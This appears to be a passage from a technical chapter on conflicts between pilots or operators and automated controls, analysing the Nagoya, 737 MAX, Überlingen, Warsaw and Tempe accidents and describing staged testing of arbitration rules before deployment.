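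Thirteen seconds after the slip, somebody engaged both autopilots. The recorders do not reveal which pilot did it, but the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission thought the crew may have wanted help in getting back to the normal descent path. In go-around mode, however, the autopilots were set to climb. The first officer kept pushing the column, which moved the elevators nose-down, and the autopilots tilted the tailplane nose-up:

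| Time | Tailplane (degrees nose-up) | Elevators (degrees nose-down) | Nose above horizon (degrees) | Speed (knots) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11:14:18 | 5.3 | 3.5 | 5.3 | 145 |
| 11:14:25 | 6.7 | 5.6 | 4.6 | 146 |
| 11:14:31 | 9.5 | 6.0 | 1.8 | 141 |
| 11:14:37 | 12.3 | 8.5 | 3.5 | 138 |
| 11:14:49 | 12.3 | 9.9 | 5.5 | 129 |
| 11:14:57 | 12.3 | 9.9 | 8.6 | 127 |
| 11:15:03 | 12.3 | 14.1 | 10.6 | 128 |
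| 11:15:11 | 12.3 | 14.1 | 21.5 | 135 |

For the first 13 seconds the first officer's efforts seemed to be working. He had also reduced power, so the nose came down and the aircraft began to descend towards its normal path. Meanwhile the tailplane was approaching its nose-up limit. By 11:15:03 the elevators had moved 10.6 degrees further down and the tailplane only 7 degrees further up, yet the nose was rising. The whole tailplane has about three times the area of the elevators, so each degree of its movement has much more effect.

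The voice recorder picked up the sound of the pitch-trim switch three times. Trimming nose-down would have been the right remedy, but the switch has no effect while an autopilot is engaged. At 11:14:49 the first officer switched off both autopilots, but the tailplane did not move. Two seconds later he told the captain, "Sir, I still cannot push it down."

The stall protection then made matters worse. When the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, passed 11.5 degrees, the system applied full power, which pushed the nose up further because the engines hang below the wings. The captain took over at 11:15:03 and pushed the column fully forward. Eight seconds later he gave up the landing and applied full power himself. The nose rose to more than 50 degrees, the aircraft stalled, and it hit the ground at about 11:15:45. Of the 271 people on board, 264 died.

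### Why pushing the column did not disconnect the autopilot

A push or pull of more than 15 kilograms on the column disconnected this aircraft's autopilot in most modes, but not in go-around mode or the final phase of an automatic landing. In those modes, enough force freed the elevators from the autopilot. Airbus intended this override as protection against an autopilot malfunction. But the autopilot kept control of the tailplane, a more powerful control surface. As the first officer pushed harder, the aircraft departed further from the climb that the autopilot was set to fly, and the autopilot applied more nose-up trim.

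From January 1991 the flight manual told pilots who met abnormal behaviour in these two modes to disconnect the autopilot and take over. It also warned that pushing against the autopilot would move the tailplane the other way. But the manual described the override as a safety device too, without explaining when to use it, and the commission thought pilots could read this as both a recommendation and a prohibition. The crew may also have known that pushing the column could help the autopilot capture the descent path, and assumed that this worked throughout the approach.

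To cancel go-around mode, the pilots had to select one new mode for the aircraft's vertical path and another for its heading. They seem to have tried pressing the button for landing mode, which had no effect.

The mode display showed "GO AROUND" throughout, and the captain pointed this out twice after the autopilots came on. The tailplane's position was harder to notice because its indicators and the turning trim wheels were on the pedestal between the seats, outside the pilots' normal view, and the cockpit was dark. Early in the aircraft's development, a tone had sounded whenever the tailplane kept moving, in both automatic and manual flight. The British regulator asked Airbus to stop the tone from sounding excessively during automatic landings, and Airbus removed it for all flight with an autopilot in command.

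The captain also could not feel how hard the column was resisting. He kept telling the first officer to push, and the first officer did not mention the resistance until 11:14:51.

Airbus had offered a modification that would probably have prevented the crash. A service bulletin of 24 June 1993 extended the 15-kilogram disconnection to go-around mode above 400 feet, after similar conflicts in 1985, 1989 and 1991. Airbus classed the change as "recommended" rather than "mandatory", so China Airlines planned to make it whenever a flight control computer next needed repair. None needed repair in the ten months before the accident. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission considered that a modified autopilot would have disconnected when the first officer pushed. Even with the modification, a pilot below 400 feet could still push against the autopilot with the same result as before.

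### The 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

The program involved in the 737 MAX crashes was the *Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System*, or MCAS. The FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020), a report to the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes it as part of a trim system that improves the aircraft's handling at certain speeds and angles of attack. The MAX's engines are larger than those of earlier 737s and make the nose rise more readily at high angles of attack, so MCAS compensated by trimming nose-down. It operated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted, and the original version could tilt the tailplane by up to 2.5 degrees in just over nine seconds.

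MCAS took its angle-of-attack reading from a single sensor. On Lion Air Flight 610, which left Jakarta on 29 October 2018, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high. While the pilots were trying to climb and make sense of instruments that disagreed, MCAS lowered the nose in response to the false reading. MCAS would not have activated with a correct reading, so its goal was compatible with the pilots', unlike in the Nagoya accident, where the crew and the autopilots had incompatible goals.

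The pilots could interrupt MCAS with the trim switches on their control columns, or stop all electric trimming with two cutout switches on the pedestal. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the movement as *runaway stabilizer*, an emergency with an existing procedure, and would act within seconds. But the Lion Air crew had never heard of MCAS. They could see and hear the trim wheels turning, though the 737's wheels also turn by themselves in normal flight. At the same time, the captain's column was shaking to warn of an approaching stall, and the displays showed disagreements in airspeed and altitude. The alert for a disagreement between the angle-of-attack sensors did not work on that aircraft.

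For about six minutes on Lion Air Flight 610 in 2018, the Boeing 737 MAX's automated trim system, MCAS, repeatedly trimmed the nose down, and the captain countered it more than 20 times. He then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter, so each MCAS activation left the tailplane trimmed further nose-down. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

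Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. Almost at once, its left angle-of-attack sensor began to show about 75 degrees, while the right one showed about 15. According to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*, the crew reported a "flight control problem" shortly before contact was lost. The flight-data recorder recorded the tailplane's movement on the trim scale, where a lower number means more nose-down and one unit is about one degree.

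| Time (UTC) | Cause of the movement | Tailplane setting |
|---|---|---|
| 05:40:00 | MCAS | 4.6 to 2.1 |
| 05:40:12 | Pilots' trim switches | 2.1 to 2.4 |
| 05:40:20 | MCAS | 2.4 to 0.4 |
| 05:40:28 | Pilots' trim switches | 0.4 to 2.3 |
| 05:43:11 | Pilots' trim switches | 2.1 to 2.3 |
| 05:43:20 | MCAS | 2.3 to 1.0 |

In total, MCAS moved the tailplane 5.8 units nose-down, and the pilots moved it back 2.4 units with their trim switches. The table's gap of more than two and a half minutes began at about 05:40:35, when the pilots used the cutout switches. MCAS issued another command six seconds later, but the tailplane did not move.

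The cutout therefore worked, but it left the tailplane about halfway between its original setting and zero. Both pilots had to pull hard to keep climbing. The engines were still at take-off power, and the force of the air on the tail increased with speed. The first officer tried to trim with the hand wheel and reported that it was not working. The pilots then evidently switched the electric trim back on and used it twice, briefly, before MCAS activated for the last time. The aircraft crashed at 05:44, killing all 157 people on board.

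### Why MCAS came back, and why pulling did not stop it

MCAS reset each time a pilot used the trim switches, as if the pilot had restored the right trim and the danger had passed. If the sensor still showed a high angle of attack five seconds after the pilot released the switches, MCAS began again with its full allowance of 2.5 degrees. It kept no running total of how far it had already moved the tailplane.

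A pilot could therefore respond to every MCAS activation and still end up with a lower tailplane setting. Suppose the setting starts at 4.6 units, MCAS subtracts 2.5 each time, and the pilot restores 1.5 (an invented figure). After four rounds the setting is 0.6. To hold level flight, the pilot had to undo each activation completely, and a distraction or a change of pilot at any moment could leave the setting lower than before.

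On earlier 737s, pulling the column back stopped electric trim from moving nose-down, so a pilot who instinctively resisted runaway trim would stop it. Boeing had to bypass this cutoff for MCAS because a pilot who reaches a high angle of attack is usually already pulling the column, which would have switched MCAS off when it was needed. But with the bypass in place, when the angle-of-attack sensor was wrong, pulling back did not stop MCAS, though a 737 pilot would have expected it to.

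### The redesign

In October 2019 Boeing described three changes to MCAS:

- MCAS turns on only if both angle-of-attack sensors agree.
- It activates only once in response to an erroneous reading.
- A maximum limit applies to its commands, and the pilot can always override them with the column.

Comparing two sensors can show that they disagree but not which one is wrong, so the redesigned program stays off when they disagree. The aircraft then loses a handling aid that it rarely needs, which is much less dangerous than acting on a false reading. The other changes matter because the comparison gives no protection if both sensors fail in the same way. The Lion Air captain countered more than 20 activations, so he could probably have coped with one. And because MCAS is now limited to what the elevators can overcome, a pilot who does not understand the problem can still keep the nose up by pulling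 back on the control column.

The US regulator published the results of its review, FAA (2020), on 18 November 2020 and allowed the aircraft to return to service. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room* lists other requirements, including a change meant to ensure that crews could recognise and respond to erroneous stabilizer movement. Airlines also had to test the angle-of-attack sensors and fly each aircraft once before returning it to service. Boeing added MCAS to its manuals and training, so crews no longer have to work out what is moving the stabilizer while they struggle to control it.

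### What the investigators blamed

The Nagoya report lists twelve causes that acted as a chain or in combination. They include the design of the go lever, the missing warning of tailplane movement, the captain's late takeover, poor coordination between the pilots, and the failure to make the modification mandatory. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, objected in comments printed with the report. It argued that the manuals were clear and that the crew had had time to recover. Pilots learn in their first hours of training to trim away a heavy column force, and in the 1989 incident a crew had saved their aircraft by turning the trim wheel by hand. The first officer had also practised this misuse of the autopilot in a simulator in 1992. (The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission found the exercise ticked off on his instructor's sheet but could not establish how he had carried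 it out.)

The BEA was right that the crew could have recovered. But its main advice was to disconnect the automation when in doubt, and the first officer did that at 11:14:49. By then the tailplane had been at 12.3 degrees for 12 seconds, so he also needed to trim it back. A rule that covers only disconnecting is incomplete for any automation that can leave a control surface far from where the pilot needs it.

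Taiwan's representative, Wan-Lee Lee, proposed a stricter test, under which a factor would be listed as a cause only if the accident would not have happened without it. The test is useful for the 737 MAX accidents, where investigators also disagreed.

Indonesian investigators attributed the Lion Air crash to a combination of design flaws, inadequate training and maintenance problems (Euronews, 2019). Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, counts nine contributing factors in their report and concludes that Boeing set the events in motion but that the crash would not have happened without the other factors. KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), a summary of the findings, notes that the aircraft had similar trouble on its previous flight, after the faulty sensor was installed. That flight's crew left an incomplete entry in the defect log, and nobody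 fixed the fault.

That previous flight is the best evidence that the pilots' actions mattered. Its crew, with a third pilot in the cockpit, used the cutout switches and completed the journey. Using the switches promptly would probably have saved Flight 610 as well. But the earlier crew did not mention the switches in their log entry, so the next pilots did not learn what had worked.

The Ethiopian final report of December 2022 puts more weight on the design. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* quotes its probable cause, which begins with repeated, uncommanded nose-down inputs from MCAS and calls the activation unrecoverable. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2022) took the unusual step of publishing its own comments after the Ethiopian bureau left them out of the report. It accepted that MCAS was a cause but argued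 that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures, and that the investigation had paid too little attention to human performance. In further comments, the NTSB (2023) disputed several other findings, including the reason for the sensor's failure. It attributed the failure to a collision with a foreign object, probably a bird, while the Ethiopian investigators blamed an electrical fault.

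By Lee's test, maintenance was a cause of the Lion Air crash, because without it the aircraft would not have had the faulty sensor. Maintenance does not explain the Ethiopian crash, where the sensor had worked until take-off. The design of MCAS was a cause of both crashes by the same test. The crews' actions may have been causes too, since an earlier cutout and lower engine power would have made recovery much more likely. But the Ethiopian pilots had the information about MCAS that Boeing issued after the first crash, and they reached for the cutout switches within 35 seconds of the first activation. The design therefore mattered most, because a procedure that fails when a crew is half a minute late or forgets to reduce power leaves too little room for ordinary human error.

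### Signs that control is opposed

A rising force on the column was the first sign of the conflict that the pilots could feel. At Nagoya, the first officer could feel that something was resisting him, but not what it was. At the end of Lion Air 610, the pilot had to pull with about 100 pounds (45 kilograms) of force. Only the pilot holding the column feels this force, so a display that showed it to both pilots could have helped the Nagoya captain understand why his instructions were not working.

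Another sign is trim that moves when neither pilot has commanded it. This is weak evidence by itself, since autopilots and other systems trim the aircraft throughout a normal flight. It is much stronger evidence when the trim moves against the pilot's push or pull on the column, because trimming normally relieves that force. At Nagoya, seven seconds after the autopilots came on, the tailplane had moved 1.4 degrees nose-up and the elevators 2.1 degrees further nose-down. A program that compared the two could have sounded an alarm then, 24 seconds before the first officer disconnected the autopilots.

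People are most likely to miss opposing commands that grow while the flight path looks normal, as with the two altitude controllers described earlier. The Nagoya aircraft was descending towards the runway while its tailplane moved to an extreme position. Lion Air 610 stayed near 5,000 feet for several minutes, and the Ethiopian aircraft kept climbing after the cutout only because its pilots were pulling. Anyone who judged these flights by altitude alone would have seen little wrong until the pilots ran out of strength or elevator travel. An alarm therefore has to measure how much control the pilots and the automation each have left. At Nagoya the tailplane had used nearly all of its nose-up range by 11:14:37, more than a minute before the crash.

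## Accidents in which the rule for settling the conflict was missing, wrong or switched off

At Nagoya and in the two 737 MAX crashes, pilots struggled against a program for control of the tail. Other accidents involved no such struggle. Two aircraft collided over Germany in 2002 because their crews followed different advice, and the rule for choosing between commands was unclear. In 1993 an Airbus ran off the end of a runway in Warsaw after its computers had held back the brakes under a rule that was wrong for the conditions. A test car that had no rule for choosing between commands killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and its developers had switched off the manufacturer's built-in emergency braking.

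### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

A Tupolev Tu-154M was carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona, and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots was flying from Bergamo to Brussels. Late in the evening, both were at 36,000 feet near Lake Constance, on paths that crossed at right angles. One controller in Zurich was responsible for both.

Each aircraft also carried TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, which tracks nearby aircraft through their radio transponders. It first issues a *traffic advisory*, a warning to look out for another aircraft. If the danger continues, it issues a *resolution advisory*, an instruction to climb or descend. The units in the two aircraft coordinate, so when one crew hears "climb", the other hears "descend".

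BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German accident investigation bureau, reconstructs the last minute from the flight recorders and the memory of the Tupolev's TCAS computer:

| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | Both crews receive a traffic advisory |
| 43 | The controller starts instructing the Tupolev to descend to 35,000 feet |
| 36 | TCAS issues "climb" in the Tupolev and "descend" in the Boeing, and both aircraft start down |
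| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction, and the Tupolev's crew acknowledges it |
| 22 | TCAS issues "increase descent" in the Boeing |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports a "TCAS descent" by radio, but the controller does not hear it |
| 8 | TCAS issues "increase climb" in the Tupolev |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people died. In the Tupolev, the "climb" advisory came just as the controller finished speaking, when the pilot was already pushing the nose down. A copilot with no assigned duties on that flight pointed out that the TCAS advisory was to climb. The instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down, and the crew continued the descent.

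Either source of advice would probably have kept the aircraft apart if both crews had followed the same one. The controller had given the Boeing no instruction to leave its altitude, so there were four possible combinations:

| | Boeing follows TCAS and descends | Boeing stays level |
|---|---|---|
| Tupolev follows TCAS and climbs | Safe | Safe |
| Tupolev follows the controller and descends | Collision | Safe |

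Each aircraft lost about 1,100 feet between the resolution advisories and the collision, so if just one had descended, it would have passed well below the other. It was even more important for both crews to follow the same rule than to follow the better adviser.

The pilots had no clear rule for what to do when TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, and the controller disagreed. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, had warned against manoeuvring opposite to a TCAS resolution advisory, but the warning was in an annex of mainly technical specifications. ICAO's operating procedures left pilots free to use their "best judgement and full authority" in a traffic conflict. The manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control, yet required pilots to follow its advice when the two disagreed. The Tupolev's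 manual treated obeying the controller as one of the most important ways to avoid a collision and TCAS as an additional instrument, but it also prohibited manoeuvres against TCAS advice. A leaflet from Europe's joint aviation authorities covered simultaneous, conflicting instructions and recommended following TCAS, but it had no legal force for either operator.

ICAO's wording reflects the principle of human-centred automation, under which the person keeps final authority. That principle works badly here because two crews each had final authority over half of a joint manoeuvre. The Boeing's pilots could descend safely only if they could predict what the Tupolev's pilots would do, and they could not predict it under a rule that left each crew to its own judgement. The BFU concluded that the only acceptable response to a resolution advisory is to follow it without delay and report it to the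 controller.

There are good reasons to make TCAS the common authority, since it recalculates the danger every second and coordinates its advice to both aircraft. The Zurich controller's radar picture updated only every 12 seconds, and he could speak to only one crew at a time. But TCAS depends on working transponders, and its advice assumes that both crews will obey. When both aircraft descended together, TCAS could not reverse its original advice, because a reversal required them to be more than 100 feet apart in the new direction and they never were.

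### What the controller could not know

*Review of the BFU's Überlingen Accident Report* (Johnson, 2004) reconstructs the events from the perspectives of both crews and the controller. This is useful for any accident in which several people or systems make decisions, because a single timeline makes it easy to forget who knew what. When the controller repeated his instruction 29 seconds before the collision, the Boeing was at 36,000 feet as far as he could tell. He did not know that seven seconds earlier its crew had received an order to descend.

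The TCAS equipment included an automatic link that could have sent the advisories to the ground, but nobody had activated it. ICAO's procedures forbade controllers from changing the path of an aircraft following a resolution advisory, but only once the pilot had reported the advisory. The Boeing's crew reported theirs 23 seconds after receiving it, because other transmissions were blocking the frequency. By then the controller was at another screen, dealing with a delayed Airbus, and he missed the message. The Boeing's descent first appeared on his radar eight seconds before the collision.

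A working link might have stopped the controller from repeating his instruction, and that repetition cut short the argument in the Tupolev's cockpit. He began giving the first instruction seven seconds before the advisories were issued, so the link could not have prevented it. The Tupolev's crew already had both the controller's instruction and the advisory, so a clear rule about which to follow would have helped them more than a better-informed controller.

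The conflict arose from failures on the ground. The controller was working alone because his colleague had gone to rest, a night-time practice that managers had tolerated for years. Maintenance had disabled the visual collision alert on his screen. An alert at the Karlsruhe control centre went off 128 seconds before the collision, and controllers there tried eleven times to telephone Zurich without getting through. To preserve the required separation, the controller would have had to order the descent a minute earlier than he did. TCAS was meant to prevent a collision when ground control failed in this way, but the unclear rule kept it from doing so.

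ICAO revised its procedures in 2003 so that pilots must follow a TCAS resolution advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, a page written for pilots, notes that crews who learned to use TCAS in the United States had always done this.

The clearer rule has not ended the problem. According to a summary of a Swiss investigation that Squawk7777 (2013) posted on a pilots' forum, a controller's clearance brought two aircraft, one of them a Germanwings Airbus A319, too close together near Bern on 10 June 2011. One crew followed TCAS at first and then switched to the controller's instructions. The aircraft passed within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles (about 1.1 kilometres) horizontally. A designer therefore has to check both that a priority rule exists and that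 people apply it under pressure. None of the Tupolev's crew had practised TCAS manoeuvres in a simulator.

### Warsaw, 14 September 1993

Lufthansa Flight 2904, an Airbus A320 with 70 people on board, landed in heavy rain. The crew knew that an earlier aircraft had reported *windshear*, a sudden change in wind, so they added 20 knots to their approach speed, as their airline's manual allowed. By the time they reached the runway, the wind had become an 18-knot tailwind, above the operating limit of 10 knots. They banked slightly to the right against the crosswind, and the right main wheels touched down first.

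The pilots wanted to slow down at once, but the aircraft's logic required evidence that it had landed. Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) gives the conditions:

- The *ground spoilers*, panels that rise from the wings to destroy lift, needed either weight on the shock absorbers of both main landing gears or a wheel speed above 72 knots on both. It took a load of at least 6,300 kilograms to compress one shock absorber.
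- The *thrust reversers*, which redirect engine thrust forwards, needed weight on both shock absorbers.
- The wheel brakes had a separate condition and needed the wheels on both sides to be spinning fast enough.

The right gear touched down 770 metres past the start of the 2,800-metre runway. The extra speed kept the wings lifting, and the left gear did not register the landing until nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. The pilots had moved the reverser levers to full about five seconds before that, but the spoilers and reversers began to work only once the left gear registered the landing. The wheel brakes took about four more seconds to work, probably because the tyres were sliding on a film of water instead of spinning up. The aircraft left the end of the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment 90 metres further on. One pilot and one passenger died.

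The pilots and the program's designers both wanted the aircraft to brake after landing. The conflict was between the pilots' and the program's readings of whether it had landed, much like the conflict between the two altimeters described earlier. The rule gave priority to the program, and the crew could not override it for the spoilers or reversers.

The same rule prevents a much worse accident in flight. Ground spoilers can make an aircraft lose lift suddenly, and a thrust reverser that opens at speed can make it uncontrollable. In May 1991 a reverser deployed on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 climbing over Thailand, and all 223 people on board died. Designers therefore have good reason to require strong evidence of a landing before either device can operate.

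Requiring agreement from both sides makes a false "landed" signal very unlikely, at the price of more late ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that each side's sensor wrongly indicates a landing in flight with probability 0.001 and misses a real one with probability 0.001, independently of the other. If the logic requires both sensors, the probability of a false signal in flight is

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

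and the probability of missing a real landing is

1 − 0.999² ≈ 0.002

If either sensor were enough, these two probabilities would be reversed. The designers chose the safer error, because a late signal usually uses up only some spare runway.

That reasoning assumes that late signals happen at random, but a rule that rarely fails on average can fail often in the conditions where failure does the most harm. In Warsaw, the wind and rain that delayed the signal also used up the spare runway length. The windshear warning led to a faster approach, the crosswind led the aircraft to touch down on one side first, the water kept the wheels from spinning up, and the tailwind carried the aircraft further along the runway.

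Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, complained that much discussion of such accidents was qualitative, which makes it impossible to judge whether a computer's behaviour was really important. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that without the delay the aircraft would have stopped with a little over 100 metres of runway to spare. If the same braking had begun when the right gear touched down, it would have started 755 metres earlier. But the aircraft was moving at 170 knots at that point instead of 154, which at its average deceleration of 2.1 metres per second squared would have added about 330 metres to the stopping distance, leaving a net gain of about 425 metres. The commission estimated that the aircraft needed about 310 metres more runway than it had.

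That margin is uncertain because brakes are less effective while the wings still carry part of the weight. The crew's choices mattered at least as much. They could have abandoned the landing and tried again, and the commission listed their decisions first among the causes. It also listed the design of the braking logic as a factor in their actions, along with a manual that gave no correction to the landing distance for the extra speed.

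The commission recommended that Airbus study an emergency override for the spoilers and reversers. An override would have helped in Warsaw, but it would also let a confused crew open the reversers in the air. Giving the system better evidence of landing might be safer than letting the crew override it. The published conditions did not use the radio altimeter, which read zero, except for one reading of two feet, in the nine seconds between the right gear's touchdown and the left's. A designer could let the spoilers extend partway when one gear is loaded and the measured height is near zero. If that signal were false, the aircraft would probably drop only a foot or two.

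### Tempe, 18 March 2018

The ride-hailing company Uber was testing a modified Volvo XC90 at night in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with a human operator behind the wheel to take over if necessary, when it struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report on the crash, the operator, Uber's driving program and Volvo's factory-installed emergency braking system could each have braked.

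Uber disabled Volvo's system whenever its own program was driving. It did this partly because the two companies' radars might interfere with each other, and partly because Volvo's brake controller had no rule for setting priorities if both programs sent it braking commands. Disabling Volvo's system removed the conflict, but it left only Uber's program, which was still under development, to detect danger.

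The program detected Herzberg long before the crash but failed to recognise what she was:

| Seconds before impact | Uber's program |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects her, and the program classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detects her, and the program classifies her as an unknown object |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification changes several times between vehicle and unknown object |
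| 2.6 | The program classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | It classifies her as an unknown object again and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path, finds steering around her impossible, and starts a one-second delay |
| 0.2 | The delay ends, an alarm sounds and the car begins to slow gradually |

Each time the classification changed, the program stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path, so it often treated a woman walking steadily across the road as stationary. It also had no provision for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

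Uber had added the one-second delay, which it called *action suppression*, because the program raised false alarms and might otherwise have braked or swerved violently for no reason. During the delay, the program held back braking while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. After that second, the car would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent a collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alarm and slow gradually. So the later the program detected a danger, the less likely the car was to brake hard, even though hard braking could have reduced the speed of impact.

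The car was moving at about 43 miles per hour when the delay began and hit Herzberg at 39. Suppose it had instead begun braking at once at 7 metres per second squared, a hard stop on a dry road. Over the remaining 22 metres or so, its speed would have fallen to

√(19.2² − 2 × 7 × 22) ≈ 8 metres per second

or about 17 miles per hour. Real brakes take a moment to reach full force, so this is somewhat optimistic, but an impact at anything like that speed is far less likely to kill. At the first detection, the car was more than 100 metres away and could have stopped in about 28 metres.

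Volvo simulated the crash with its own system switched on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. The system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product, so the results deserve some caution, but they suggest that the system would probably have saved her if it had been on.

The design relied on the operator to make up for both programs. She had been watching a television show on her phone, and she looked down about six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before it. The alarm sounded a fifth of a second before the impact. The safety board named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. Until a few months earlier, Uber had put two people in each test car. As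 in the Zurich control room, the organisation had removed the second person who might have noticed the first one's lapse. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

Uber's worry about false alarms was reasonable, because a needless emergency stop can also cause a crash. But a developer who delays one safeguard because it is unreliable needs another that works during the delay, and Uber had switched off Volvo's system. After the crash, Uber removed the delay and changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's system could stay on. The companies also agreed on the missing rule, which set out which program's braking command would prevail in which circumstances.

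### What 37 accidents have in common

In their 2006 review, Sheridan and Nadler examined 37 accidents in aviation, other vehicles, process control and other complex systems, and grouped the lessons about causes under design, procedures, management and training. Faulty design was the main problem at the chemical reactor whose computer held the cooling water at a low rate. The shooting down of the helicopters over Iraq, where nobody close to the work had authority over both commands, was mainly a failure of management.

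The same headings fit the three accidents described here, two of which the review could have included and one of which came twelve years later:

| | Überlingen | Warsaw | Tempe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nobody had activated the link to the ground | The test for landing was too strict for a light, uneven touchdown | The delay and the disabled emergency brakes |
| Procedures | Contradictory guidance on TCAS | No landing-distance correction for extra speed | No priority between the two braking programs |
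| Management | One controller left alone at night | An unusual crew, in which one captain was testing another | One operator per car, with weak oversight |
| Training | No simulator practice with TCAS | No evidence of a central role | Little to counter inattention during automatic driving |

Nearly every cell has an entry, which is a reason to distrust any tally that assigns each accident a single cause. The result would depend on which column or row the investigator considered first. The recurring pattern is more useful to a designer than a count. A gap in the rule can go unnoticed for years while an alert controller, a dry runway or an attentive operator makes up for it, and the accident happens when that help is missing too.

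### Why accidents cannot show which rule is best

Accident reports leave out the conflicts that were settled safely, so an analyst comparing two arbitration rules also needs to know how many conflicts each rule settled without harm. Suppose rule A handles 90,000 conflicts and fails once in every 10,000, while rule B handles 10,000 conflicts and fails five times in every 10,000. Rule A produces nine accidents and rule B produces five. Someone who read only those 14 reports might conclude that A is the more dangerous rule, although B is five times as likely to fail.

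Überlingen therefore shows that mixing two rules can be fatal, but not how often following TCAS prevents or causes a collision. The better argument for giving TCAS priority is that it coordinates its advice between aircraft and updates it every second. Warsaw also shows a weakness in the test for landing, but not how many aircraft that test has protected in flight. If Airbus had removed the test because of Warsaw alone, it might have prevented a rare runway accident but made a worse one in the air more likely.

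Feary and Roth write in *Some Challenges in the Design of Human-Automation Interaction for Safety-Critical Systems* that automation has improved reliability and safety overall but has introduced new kinds of failure. They say rare events with several interacting causes are especially hard to assess. Thirty-seven accidents are a small sample for assessing such events, and they come from industries with very different machines. Reviewers also tend to pick thoroughly investigated accidents, so minor or poorly recorded failures are probably missing.

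Near misses provide some of the evidence missing from accidents, because they are more common and the people involved survive to explain what they did. In the Bern near miss, a crew abandoned TCAS advice years after ICAO had clarified the rule. But reports of near misses are also selective, since a crew that resolves a conflict smoothly may have nothing to report.

Automatic records are better for estimating rates. If aircraft sent every resolution advisory to the ground, over a link like the one that was inactive at Überlingen, analysts could count how often crews followed the advice and compare how far apart the aircraft passed when they did and when they didn't. A robot or a car can likewise record every time a person and a program issued opposing commands, including the many cases that ended well.

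## How to test an arrangement before people depend on it

Records of opposed commands come from machines already in service, but a designer needs some of that evidence sooner. Four kinds of test can supply it, and it makes sense to run them in order from cheapest to most expensive: scripted conflicts on paper, fast computer simulation, simulation with people, and limited use of the real machine. The designer should write down which results would stop the release before the first test, because a team that has spent a year on a machine will otherwise be tempted to explain away a bad result.

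### What each stage can reveal

The paper test starts from the inventory of decision elements and their goals. For every group of elements that can move the same thing, the designer writes a short script describing the situation and what each element senses and commands. Further scripts add a lost radio link, a false sensor reading, a crashed program or an operator who doesn't respond. Two people who did not write the arbitration rule then work out separately what the machine would do. If their answers differ, the rule is ambiguous, as the guidance on TCAS was before the Überlingen collision. If neither finds an answer, the rule has a gap. Because they work without a time limit, the test cannot show whether an operator would apply the rule correctly in two seconds.

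A fast simulation runs the machine, its programs and a simulated person much faster than real time. It can try thousands of combinations of speed, sensor error and reaction time, which makes it good at finding timing faults. Its weakness is that the simulated person makes only the mistakes the modeller thought of.

In *Human Transient Into-the-Loop Simulation for NGATS* (2006), Sheridan, Bürki-Cohen and Corker recommend starting simulations with real people as soon as designers have defined the human and computer roles, because even crude simulations can expose slow responses and misunderstandings. Waiting for finished displays makes it more expensive to change the roles. They also recommend using simulations with people to test how a crew recovers from an automation failure.

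Such sessions are slow and costly, so they involve few people. If no failure occurs in n independent trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 percent confidence. Thirty clean trials can't rule out a failure rate of one in ten, and showing a rate below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 trials. Each participant can also be surprised only once, since someone who has met one unexpected takeover will watch for the next.

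Short sessions can also mislead. In *Adaptive function allocation for human-machine systems*, Lagu studied a system that moved work between a person and a machine, and found no strong evidence that the level of automation settled within 30 minutes. Lagu's other experiment is a reason to test the complete arrangement as well as its parts. Adaptive allocation reduced errors overall, but using heart rate to trigger a partial reallocation produced more than twice as many errors as the other combinations.

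The simulator can distort the result. *Temporal fidelity in flight simulators* (1988) explains that a simulator adds a delay between the operator's input and what she sees, which makes the system less stable. Testers may therefore reject a sound arrangement because the simulator is slow, or accept a bad one because the simulator leaves out the real robot's radio delay.

In limited use, the real machine works at low speed in a few places, with a second person holding an independent stop switch. At first the program might only log the commands it would have given, so that the team can compare them with the operator's. This stage can reveal situations that nobody scripted, but it can also miss rare failures, since 300 hours without a failure are still consistent with a rate of one in 100 hours. If the team changes the rule at any stage, it should go back to the paper test, because a fix can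 create a new gap.

### Eight measures of how a design divides the work

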